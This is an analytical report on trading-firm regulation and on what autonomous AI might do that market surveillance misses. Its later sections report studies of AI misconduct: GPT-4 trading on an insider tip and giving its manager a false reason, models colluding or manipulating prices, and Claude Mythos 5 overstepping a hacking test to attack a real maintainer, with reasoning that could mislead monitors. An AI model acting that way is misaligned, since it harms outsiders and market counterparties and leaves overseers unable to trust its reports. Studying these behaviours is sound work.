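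In September 2026, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were seeking information from global banks about their exposures to trading firms including Jane Street and Citadel Securities, according to Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures*, which relays the Financial Times. They wanted to know how much risk each bank was willing to take, how its exposures changed during the day and how it controlled them. A bank that checks only at the end of the day can miss a dangerous position that a client opened and closed earlier that day.

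The SEC sent subpoenas to large banks for information about trading by Situational Awareness. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) notes that such an inquiry does not mean the fund is its target and may end without any action. The fund said it would cooperate. As reported, none of the regulators' questions to banks concerned what the trading firms' software could do. The regulators were worried about whether a loss could spread to a bank. That is a sensible concern, but it would lead them to an unusual AI system only if the system also threatened a firm's ability to pay.

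### The eight cases compared

The table lists these four cases alongside the four sudden failures. "Time to discovery" is the time from the start of the harm or misconduct until someone recognised it, unless otherwise noted.

| Case | What failed | Time to discovery | Who discovered it | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Similar portfolios lost money together, probably after a forced sale | Days | The funds, from their own losses | Reports of losses; an academic reconstruction after about six weeks |
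| Flash Crash, 2010 | A large automated sale met too few lasting buyers | Minutes | Anyone watching prices | Market prices; final official report after almost five months |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | An incomplete software update restarted old code | Minutes, though the faulty code had been there for seven years | Knight's staff and other traders | Market prices; SEC order after 14 months |
| Citigroup, 2022 | A typing mistake passed through weak controls | About 11 minutes | The trader who made it | Market prices; regulators' full account after two years |
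| Sarao, 2009–2015 | A trader used software to place false orders | Nine months until an exchange questioned his mass cancellations; nearly six years until charges | Exchanges saw warning signs; a whistleblower brought the CFTC an analysis | Criminal and civil charges |
| Two Sigma, 2019–2023 | Staff could alter live models without authorisation | About 21 months for the alleged tampering; staff knew of the weakness for over four years | The firm | Press reports of a letter to investors |
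| Jane Street in India, 2023–2025 | Alleged manipulation of share indices | About 14 and a half months from the courtroom disclosure to SEBI's order | SEBI, after press coverage of the firm's own lawsuit | The lawsuit, then SEBI's order |
| Jane Street's loss, 2026 | Investments fell in value; no known software fault | Two weeks from the end of the month until the public knew | The firm, which told prospective lenders | A press report on the refinancing |

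Any such table omits cases that nobody has discovered and those that a firm found and corrected in private. The three cases of alleged misconduct or weak control here would represent about six serious hidden problems if outsiders eventually learn of half of them, or about sixty if they learn of one in twenty. The table provides no evidence about which proportion is closer to the truth. It also makes discovery look faster than it is, because a problem that began in 2020 and will come to light in 2035 is not yet listed.

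## What rules followed, and did they work?

After the failures of 2010 and 2012, regulators in America and Europe required firms to check their orders and exchanges to pause trading when prices move too far. The SEC also required a central record of all orders in American shares and options. The CFTC spent more than four years seeking access to trading firms' source code without a subpoena, then gave up.

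### Order checks at American brokers

The SEC's market access rule applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. Before the rule, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders unchecked under the broker's name. A broker's systems must reject an order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an implausible price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. A trading firm that is a registered broker runs the controls itself, and other firms trade through a broker that runs them.

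The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's system failed, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate a few months earlier. Merrill Lynch had order limits too, but set some of them uselessly high. In 2016 the SEC fined it $12.5 million over at least 15 market disruptions. For one stock that normally traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days of normal trading. Brokers choose their own limits, so a broker can have every required control and still block almost no orders.

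Such cases show how the rule fails but not how often it works, because the public never hears about the orders that brokers block. The rule's effect also depends on whether brokers expect punishment for weak controls that have not yet caused harm. A missing order limit that has not caused a loss is a technical violation. Hodgkins writes in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the SEC now gives fraud priority over technical violations and that its enforcement activity has fallen drastically.

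### Testing and kill switches in Europe

In the European Union, Article 17 of MiFID II, a law on financial markets, has governed algorithmic trading since January 2018. Under RTS 6, the technical standard that details its requirements, firms must test an algorithm before using it, monitor its orders in real time and have a kill switch, a control that immediately cancels open orders. They must also assess their own compliance every year. The rules bind investment firms and some other traders that are members of an exchange. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

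Citigroup's London business was under the British version when it sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in May 2022. After that crash, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' order checks across the EU. Most firms had them, but the quality varied, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing is guidance for supervisors and does not bind firms, but several of its points address known failures:

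- Every firm needs "hard blocks", limits that a trader cannot override. Citigroup's trader had dismissed hundreds of warnings.
- A firm that splits a large order into small ones must check the running total as well as each piece. Knight's old code kept sending small orders after it had filled the large ones.
- A firm's systems must be able to handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months.

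ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests an algorithm only when a single update changes its average order size by more than 10%, and each week's update raises the size by 2%. Orders are 10.4% larger after five weeks and have doubled after 36, but no update has triggered a test. ESMA therefore suggests that firms consider retesting whenever they retrain a machine-learning component. A firm that retrains constantly, as Jane Street does, could then be testing almost all the time.

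The European rules come closer than the American ones to requiring information about the model itself. A regulator can require a firm to describe its trading strategies, and the firm's compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work. ESMA infers that firms should be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, although neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI.

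However, these duties apply only when a computer determines some part of an order, such as its price, size or timing. The rules cover a price model that feeds an automated strategy, but not software that alerts a trader to an opportunity if the trader then acts without an algorithm. They probably would not cover an agent that writes research code or reads staff messages, even if it were the firm's most capable system.

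The best evidence on how trading firms follow these rules is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten principal trading firms of different sizes. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and supporting documents, then asked for more data and met firms to discuss particular concerns. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, and self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. Firms usually introduced new algorithms gradually, starting with small trades that staff watched closely.

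Most of the weaknesses were in work that requires someone to question the algorithm. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. Some simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Some firms looked for signs of manipulation mainly after trading had begun, although they could have tested for it beforehand. A few self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, including the training of compliance staff. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved.

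The FCA's review found gaps that the firms' own yearly assessments had missed or left open, so outside checks are useful. But the FCA relied largely on documents the firms had written and did not measure whether better-rated firms had fewer accidents. Its published findings never mention artificial intelligence or machine learning.

### Pauses for the whole market

American exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. They close for the day if it reaches 20%. These market-wide circuit breakers date from the crash of October 1987. The exchanges lowered the thresholds after the Flash Crash, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9% without reaching the old limit of 10%.

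The 7% breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the pauses had calmed the market without harming it. The claim that they calmed the market is harder to accept than the claim that they did no harm, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them and the Federal Reserve was making emergency interventions in the same weeks.

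China fared much worse with its first market-wide breaker, which took effect in January 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the exchanges closed after less than half an hour, including the pause. The Chinese regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

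The small gap between the two thresholds probably made matters worse. After the first pause, at a 5% fall, the index had to drop only another 2.1% to reach the 7% threshold. In the American system, it has to drop another 6.5% after the first pause to reach the second threshold. A Chinese investor who feared being unable to sell for the rest of the day had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, which pushed the index towards the second threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. The same kind of safeguard can therefore calm a market or speed up its fall, depending on where the thresholds are set.

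### Price bands for single shares

The Flash Crash also led to Limit Up-Limit Down, a system that stops individual American shares from trading too far from their recent price. Exchanges began using it in 2013. For large companies' shares, the band during most of the day is

reference price × (1 ± 0.05),

where the reference price is roughly the average over the previous five minutes. A share with a reference price of $50 can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

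A working band would prevent the one-cent trades of May 2010. But on 24 August 2015 the system paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. The pauses added to the confusion, because traders could not work out what many funds were worth while some of the shares they held were not trading. In June 2024 a software fault in the system that publishes the bands let Berkshire Hathaway's main shares, worth more than $600,000 each, trade at $185.10. The exchange cancelled those trades.

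Bands also do little to stop a steady fall. The reference price follows the market down, so a share could lose 1% every five minutes, or 54% over a full trading day, without leaving its band. Staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee also warn that price bands may not protect markets well enough if many AI systems make the same trades at once. The quantitative funds' losses of August 2007 fit that concern, since they built up over days and involved moderate moves in many shares.

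### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Investigators of the 2010 Flash Crash had to assemble records from many exchanges and firms. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks every quote, order and trade in American shares and options, according to *Victory for liberty*, an article by CEI, an advocacy group that opposes the database. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020.

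The database has already been useful. When GameStop's share price soared in January 2021, SEC staff used it to find that the number of accounts trading the stock each day had risen from under 10,000 to nearly 900,000 within the month. Before the database existed, they would have had to collect records from a great many brokers to learn this.

The database does not cover futures, so it would have missed both the large E-mini sale of May 2010 and Sarao's false orders. It records what a firm did in the market, but not the software or reasoning behind it.

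The database's future is uncertain, mainly because of its cost and disagreement over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding plan as arbitrary but left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court objected mainly that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC then approved a temporary plan that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the brokers on either side.

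Brokers therefore pay two thirds. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* gives a forecast total of roughly $196 million for 2025, which would make the brokers' share about $131 million a year. An earlier projection of the total exceeded $248 million, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said costs had "ballooned beyond belief".

Citadel Securities, whose orders the database records, is one of its leading opponents. *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending* (Corso, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC refused the firm's request to immediately stop the operators from spending money collected under the old plan. Citadel Securities and a trade group then challenged a later SEC order in the same appeals court. SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) supports them on behalf of the wider securities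 industry, and the *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) also supports them. Citadel Securities has an interest in paying and disclosing less, but it is right about the overspending.

In August 2026 Atkins wrote that the SEC might scrap the present arrangement and oversee trading data directly, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that FINRA and the industry association SIFMA had both called for changes to the arrangement's funding and oversight. Direct control might end the dispute between exchanges and brokers, but it would also make the database depend more on the SEC's budget and priorities.

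### System failures and fund reports

Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading venues to test their systems, prepare for breakdowns and report serious problems to the SEC promptly. It does not cover most trading firms, so it does not require a market maker to report a fault like Knight's, as an exchange would have to.

In 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to the largest brokers, measured by their assets or share of trading. This would probably have included the biggest market makers. Some large trading firms would have had to report serious system failures even when no price moved. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. On the same day it dropped a plan to make brokers and investment advisers address conflicts of interest arising from AI and similar technology. Exchanges have continued to suffer failures under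 Regulation SCI, so its main benefit may be that the regulator learns of them.

Form PF gives regulators confidential information about private funds. Since the 2008 financial crisis, SEC-registered advisers with at least $150 million in such funds have had to report their funds' size and borrowing, and large hedge fund advisers have had to report much more. The original form included a question about what share of a hedge fund's value its managers traded with high-frequency strategies, which was about the closest it came to covering technology. In 2023 the SEC added a requirement that large hedge fund advisers report extreme losses within 72 hours.

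Proprietary trading firms do not file Form PF because they have no outside fund investors. Their registered brokers file financial reports, but these concern the broker's ability to pay its debts. So when Jane Street lost $15 billion in July 2026, regulators received no direct report from the firm through Form PF. A hedge fund with a comparable loss might have had to file one within three days.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

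The CFTC's proposed *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT, went further than any of these rules because it covered the programs themselves. All the commissioners voted to publish it for comment. It would have required some proprietary traders to register with the agency for the first time, and it set out risk controls for trading firms, their brokers and futures exchanges.

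Firms would also have had to keep a "source code repository" containing every program they used in live trading, with a record of who had changed the code, when and why. They would have had to keep the code for five years and show it to the CFTC or the Department of Justice on request, without a subpoena, according to Katten's *Proposed CFTC Regulation To Impact Algorithmic Trading and Traders*. The proposal allowed this by treating code as an ordinary business record, but National Law Review's *CFTC issues sweeping proposed rulemaking regarding automated trading* calls source code an automated trading firm's "lifeblood" and its most valuable intellectual property.

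According to Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC proposes rules on automated trading* (2015), Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo voted to publish the proposal but objected that officials could inspect the code at any time and for any reason. He also objected that the definition of algorithmic trading was broad enough to include simple spreadsheets.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a revised version of the proposal, includes the responses to it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, called access to code the proposal's most important and effective provision. It argued that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. The investigations of Sarao and Jane Street support at least part of this argument, since in both cases the regulators had records of the trades but still needed evidence of intent.

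Even some industry groups accepted that firms should preserve their code. Most objections concerned the terms of access. Firms feared that hackers would steal code from government computers or that officials would leak it, and some argued that inspection without a subpoena was unconstitutional. Others doubted that the CFTC's staff could understand the code. Several pointed out that code alone rarely explains a particular trade, because a program's behaviour also depends on its settings and the market data it received.

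The CFTC replied that it had never planned to collect everyone's code or look at it routinely. In November 2016 it narrowed the proposal so that staff would need a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for records that the commissioners had to approve, to see the code. They might read it at the firm's offices or on computers with no network connection. In response to the point about missing context, the CFTC also asked firms to keep their systems' activity logs.

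The revised definition of source code included formulas, settings, programs built into chips and the "parameters used to carry out the trading". That wording might have covered a neural network's trained values, although the CFTC probably meant ordinary settings.

The revised proposal also covered fewer firms. Some critics had feared that thousands of traders would have to register. The new version applied to firms that averaged at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months, according to Mondaq's *CFTC revises Reg AT proposal*, which puts the number of newly registered firms at about 50. The CFTC expected the rules to cover about 120 firms in all. Sarao had traded almost five times the threshold on one day in April 2010, though his average may have been lower.

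The commissioners approved the revision by two votes to one, with Giancarlo against. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), he argued that the CFTC could already obtain source code with a subpoena. A firm can contest a subpoena's scope, timing and method, but he believed it could not contest a special call. Both required a vote of the commissioners, so he thought a special call would be no faster. He also noted that the rule did not promise to keep code off networked computers or return it afterwards, and that hackers had taken 21.5 million records from another federal agency. He warned that if the CFTC could demand code, foreign governments would demand it from American technology companies too.

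Giancarlo was right that a special call would not have been much faster than a subpoena. But CFTC staff typically use subpoenas to investigate possible violations, and the special call was meant for understanding unusual events before anyone was suspected of breaking the law. After the Flash Crash, for example, investigators could have had good reason to read the programs involved without suspecting any one firm. A right to contest special calls, together with firm promises on security, might have met much of Giancarlo's objection while preserving the CFTC's power to make them.

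The CFTC never voted on a final rule. Giancarlo became its chairman in 2017. In June 2020, under his successor, Heath Tarbert, the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw Regulation AT. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) also stated that the agency would not pursue proposals to make firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the earlier plan a "likely unconstitutional" overreach.

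In its place, the CFTC adopted three general principles in December 2020 (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC approves electronic trading and bankruptcy rulemakings in year's final open meeting*). They require futures exchanges to have rules for preventing, detecting and limiting disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and to tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its rules and controls are reasonably designed for this purpose. Trading firms have no direct duties under the principles, but they must follow the exchanges' rules.

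Two commissioners thought this changed very little. Rostin Behnam observed that the principles were three sentences long and that the CFTC believed exchanges were already doing most of what the principles required. Dan Berkovitz supported publishing them but opposed abandoning Regulation AT. He accepted that parts of it "may have been a bridge too far" but thought its analysis of the risks was still useful. Behnam later led the CFTC for about four years and did not revive Regulation AT.

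In the autumn of 2019, messages in one interest-rate futures market increased tenfold, reportedly because of runaway algorithms. The exchange raised its penalties and began to disconnect repeat offenders. Behnam argued that a CFTC rule could have prevented the problem, but a supporter of the new principles could answer that the exchange had solved it without one.

### Was restraint the right choice?

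Most of these rules followed a crisis or an accident, and few of them deal with a trading firm's models.

| Rule | What came before it | Whom it binds | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule, 2010 | Unchecked customer orders; the Flash Crash, while the SEC was considering the rule | Brokers | Orders |
| Form PF, 2011 | The 2008 financial crisis | Advisers to private funds | Holdings, borrowing, losses |
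| Consolidated Audit Trail, 2012 | The Flash Crash | Exchanges, FINRA and brokers | Orders and trades in shares and options |
| Price bands, 2013 | The Flash Crash | Everyone who trades American shares | Prices |
| Regulation SCI, 2014 | Exchange failures and Knight | Exchanges, clearing houses, some trading venues | Their own systems |
| MiFID II Article 17 and RTS 6, 2018 | The 2008 crisis and the Flash Crash | Investment firms and some other exchange members | Orders, strategies and tests |
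| CFTC risk principles, 2020 | The Flash Crash, Knight and the dispute over Regulation AT | Futures exchanges | Disruptions |

The rules also rely heavily on firms to judge themselves. Brokers set their own order limits and certify their own controls, and European firms write their own yearly assessments. A firm could comply with every rule in the table without telling a regulator what its best model can do besides trade.

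Serious arguments support this restraint. Tarbert argued that firms and exchanges understand their systems better than any regulator and that a fixed list of controls soon goes out of date. Regulation AT's list dated from 2015, and by 2020 futures trading had grown by more than half and markets had been through their most volatile period on record. Quintenz added that firms have strong reasons to avoid accidents, and cited industry surveys showing that price limits and trading halts had spread widely since 2010.

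Markets seem to cope better with sudden errors than they did in 2010. Electronic exchanges kept working through the panic of March 2020, while some trading floors had to close. When Citigroup entered a mistaken order in 2022, the bank's controls and slow selling algorithm kept almost all of it from being sold. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from regulation, because firms and exchanges were also adding safeguards voluntarily.

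But Quintenz's argument from self-interest works only where the firm bears the loss, and even then it can fail, as it did at Knight. A firm or trader that profits from a problem has a reason not to disclose it. Sarao made money from his false orders, and the alleged tampering at Two Sigma raised the firm's total gains. The rules that have worked best stop bad orders or slow falling prices. They offer much less protection against a system that makes money, keeps its orders within the limits and causes harm in some other way.

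## What could an autonomous AI do that market surveillance would miss?

Market surveillance can find a false order or a sudden burst of trading because both leave traces in an exchange's records. But an autonomous system could distort a market with orders that look ordinary individually. It could also do harm without trading at all, for example by breaking into another company's computers, which the exchange would have no record of. AI systems have done both in tests, though none of the tests took place at a trading firm.

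### Two traders who hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated traders can, "without agreement, communication, or intent", earn more than they would under competition. The researchers first worked out in theory when well-informed traders could collude, then replaced those traders with reinforcement learning programs, which try actions and repeat the ones that earn more.

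Traders can each make more money if they all hold back. Suppose two firms both know that a share is worth $1 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by about 47 cents. If the firms compete, each does best by buying 707 shares. Together they raise the price by 67 cents, and each makes $236. If each buys only 530 shares, the price rises by 50 cents and each makes $265, an eighth more. The dollar amounts are invented, but the proportions come from *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), which studies a market of this kind.

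Each firm has an incentive to cheat. If one buys 795 shares while the other stays at 530, the first makes $298 and the second makes $199. Dou and colleagues describe two mechanisms that can still keep both firms buying less.

The first is a price-trigger strategy, which deters cheating by punishing it. Both traders keep their orders small until the price moves further than those orders should have moved it, then trade competitively for a while. A trader who cheats by placing a larger order gains $33 in that round but loses $29 in each competitive round that follows, so two such rounds make cheating unprofitable. This works only in a quiet market. The cheater's extra shares raise the price by 12.5 cents, so if other people's random orders typically move it by 47 cents in either direction, neither trader can tell whether the other has cheated.

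The second mechanism, over-pruning bias, is a learning error that appears in noisier markets. A learning program keeps a score for each order size it has tried. Suppose random buying lifts the price by another 80 cents. A trader who bought 530 shares then loses $159, while one who bought 795 loses $338. The large order gets such a bad score that the program stops trying it and never corrects the score, even though the large order earns more on average. Good luck causes no matching error, because the program keeps using an order size with a high score and soon corrects the score. Both programs therefore drift towards small orders without either having to punish the other.

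Tran and Yu built a test to tell these mechanisms apart. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for one round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Programs of the type Dou and colleagues used had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to a cartel's level of restraint, but when one was forced to deviate, its rival did not react and the deviation was profitable. In a much quieter market the rival did react, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. At least in these runs, the restraint came mostly from the learning error.

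Surveillance staff would have no suspicious order to investigate in either case. Each firm buys shares it wants and keeps them. It buys fewer than it would under competition, but an outsider could not tell without knowing what the firm believed the share was worth. The extra profit comes from whoever trades with the two firms, and prices reflect less of what the firms know. Tran and Yu's test would expose the difference, but it requires a working copy of the trading programs, and regulators normally have only the orders.

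### Language models in test markets

Language models can also collude, though how much they do depends on the conditions. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put language models in a simulated market where buyers and sellers continuously posted offers. Sellers colluded much more when they could send each other messages. They colluded less under regulatory oversight, but sooner and more strongly when someone pressed them for higher profits. Mixing models from different companies did not always reduce collusion.

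Tran and Yu found much less collusion when models could only trade. They tested language models up to GPT-5.5 without telling them to cooperate or punish, and the models earned no more than competitive profits. In one market, a very small model that they trained by reinforcement learning earned about 15% more than the competitive level. But it had merely learned to copy a number from its instructions into its order, and it did the same when it traded alone.

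In a separate game where two firms set prices for customers, only one of nine models, GPT-5.2, punished a rival's price cuts. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. The models' writing did not reliably match their behaviour, and several wrote about price wars they never started.

A model can also manipulate prices without sending a suspicious order. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment in which a learning program traded and controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. Another trader in the simulation bought and sold according to the mood of the posts. The program learned to manipulate that trader and raised its profit by about 50%. An exchange would see only a trader who bought before a rise. Investigators would have to connect the trades with the posts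 to find the manipulation.

Trading agents that read the news can be exploited in a similar way. In another study in the survey, researchers generated fake financial news and refined it based on how a trading agent reacted. About 69% of the false items reached the agent's decision, and 27% changed its trade. The agent that placed the resulting orders would appear responsible, even though the false news came from elsewhere.

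### GPT-4 and the insider tip

In the best-known experiment on AI misconduct in trading, run in 2023, the safety organisation Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a trading agent for a simulated firm and put it under pressure to perform. The model received an insider tip. According to Ren and colleagues, it traded on the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a false reason. The strongest instruction against illegal trading reduced the rate of such trades to nearly zero.

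GPT-4 is long out of date, and the experimenters designed the situation to tempt it. Later tests have compared newer models' actions with their explanations. *ReguSim* (2026) simulates a market with trading rules and separately records an agent's reasoning, the order it tries to place, whether the system blocks the order and what a monitor can see. An agent may correctly mention a restriction on reselling certain shares and then try to sell them anyway.

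Monitors built from language models had trouble too. They relied partly on names that revealed each trader's role, and removing the names lowered their accuracy score by 8 to 18 points, according to Ren and colleagues. A simple program trained on labelled examples did better.

In Alpha Arena, a competition with real money, six frontier models traded cryptocurrency derivatives and had to justify each trade. Most lost money, and in one test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. ReguSim and Alpha Arena show that a firm cannot rely on an agent's own account of why it traded. Neither repeats the insider-tip test, so they do not show how often a 2026 model would trade on such a tip.

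### Whose intent?

Many laws against market abuse depend on what a person intended. Spoofing, for example, requires an intent to cancel the order. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, prohibits any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud". A program that has learned to hold back its orders may have no plan a court could recognise, and its programmers may never have considered that it could learn to do this.

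In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) uses this point against Dou and colleagues, arguing that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. His argument fits the usual meaning of "collusion", and competition law also targets agreements between people. But the traders on the other side lose the same amount whether the restraint came from a secret meeting or a learning error.

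Insider-trading law has a related problem because American courts based it on duties. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* explains that an insider with important private information must disclose it or refrain from trading, while an outsider breaks the law by using such information in breach of a duty to its source. The agent in the GPT-4 experiment had no legal duties, and it gave a false explanation to the manager, who would have had some. A prosecutor might not find anyone who knew the real reason for the trade.

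Manabat finds no American statute or SEC rule specifically on insider trading by AI, but warns that firms could still be liable under existing law. The uncertainty gives firms an incentive not to investigate why a profitable model makes money. If a manager discovers what the model is doing and leaves it running, intent becomes much easier to prove, so a firm that never investigates may be in a better legal position than one that does.

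### Profiting from a crisis

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity" to make a profit, according to *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*. Such models might then exploit other trading firms' weaknesses and trigger or amplify large moves in share or bond prices.

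Suppose a firm makes $1 million on a calm day and $5 million on a volatile one. If some pattern of trading raises the chance of a volatile day from 5% to 6%, it adds an average of $40,000 a day to the firm's profit. A program that learns only from profit would be rewarded for repeating the pattern, even if nobody had told it about crises.

This would be hard to learn from experience, because crises are rare and have many causes. A program would need a great many days of trading to detect a one-point change in their frequency. A general agent might not need that experience, since it could infer from books and news reports that panics are profitable for market makers. The Bank described this as a risk but did not report that any model had behaved this way.

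The Bank has since begun testing, but mainly for the different danger of herding, in which many AI agents make the same trades at once. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. It said it was running simulations and working with other countries to study how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

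The evidence on herding is mixed. In Federal Reserve experiments described by Ren and colleagues, language models herded less than people did, but another study found that language models readily copied analysts' ratings, even fake ones. Even if the agents in a market act independently, one of them could have learned to profit from a panic, and a test for herding could miss it.

### Harm without a trade

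The best-documented case of an AI agent acting against outsiders comes from a cybersecurity test. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to hack into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had deliberately connected the exercise to the real internet and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Nobody had told the models in the tests to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

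In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI's security team discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

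The model had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to find out whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run. When the summary included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

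Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". This could mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, because the text contains the excuse as well as the plan. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

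Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Two others did so in 7% or 8%, and the remaining four in 1% or less. The newer Claude models had low rates, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often, so they may behave worse when they do not. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because it usually stated that the results it received were fabricated.

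These results may not carry over to a trading firm. A hacking exercise invites a model to attack something, unlike a request to clean price data, and a firm that rents a model would normally have the supplier's safeguards switched on. But research and coding agents at trading firms do long, difficult tasks with internet access, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training for good behaviour works less well on such tasks. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its main stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account. An agent with company email, passwords and money would face fewer of these obstacles.

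Suppose a trading firm tells an agent to improve its forecasts of company profits. The agent breaks into a data supplier's computers and copies figures that the supplier has not yet published. If the firm trades on them, surveillance staff might notice a series of well-timed purchases, but could mistake them for the result of good forecasting. If the agent instead takes software or runs its own programs on the supplier's computers, no trade follows, so market surveillance cannot detect it.

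A firm would also have trouble finding such conduct in its own records, especially if it had deleted its agents' logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August, when it was collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then ran an automated first pass over about 481 million transcripts, had another model review the 9.2 million selected, and found no further cases as serious.

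### Which financial rule would apply?

Ren and colleagues describe the rules and guidance relevant to AI agents in finance. The table's right-hand column applies the main ones to an agent that a trading firm uses only for research or coding.

| Rule or guidance | What it covers | Would it reach the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 (EU) | Testing, monitoring and records of trading algorithms | Probably not, unless the agent determines part of an order |
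| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US) | Secure storage of brokers' electronic records | It covers the firm's books, but not the agent's internal log |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report (US) | Testing, monitoring and human oversight of AI agents at brokers | Yes, if a broker runs the agent, but this is guidance |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Risks from models used by banks | No, it excludes generative and agentic AI |
| PRA's model risk principles (UK) | Models that inform business decisions, including AI | Possibly for research, but only at firms the PRA supervises |

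FINRA's report comes closest. It warns about agents that act beyond their user's authority, which fairly describes what Mythos 5 did. It expects brokers to oversee their agents but does not tell them to look for attacks on outsiders or to report any they find. A trading group could also run its research agents in a company that is not a broker.

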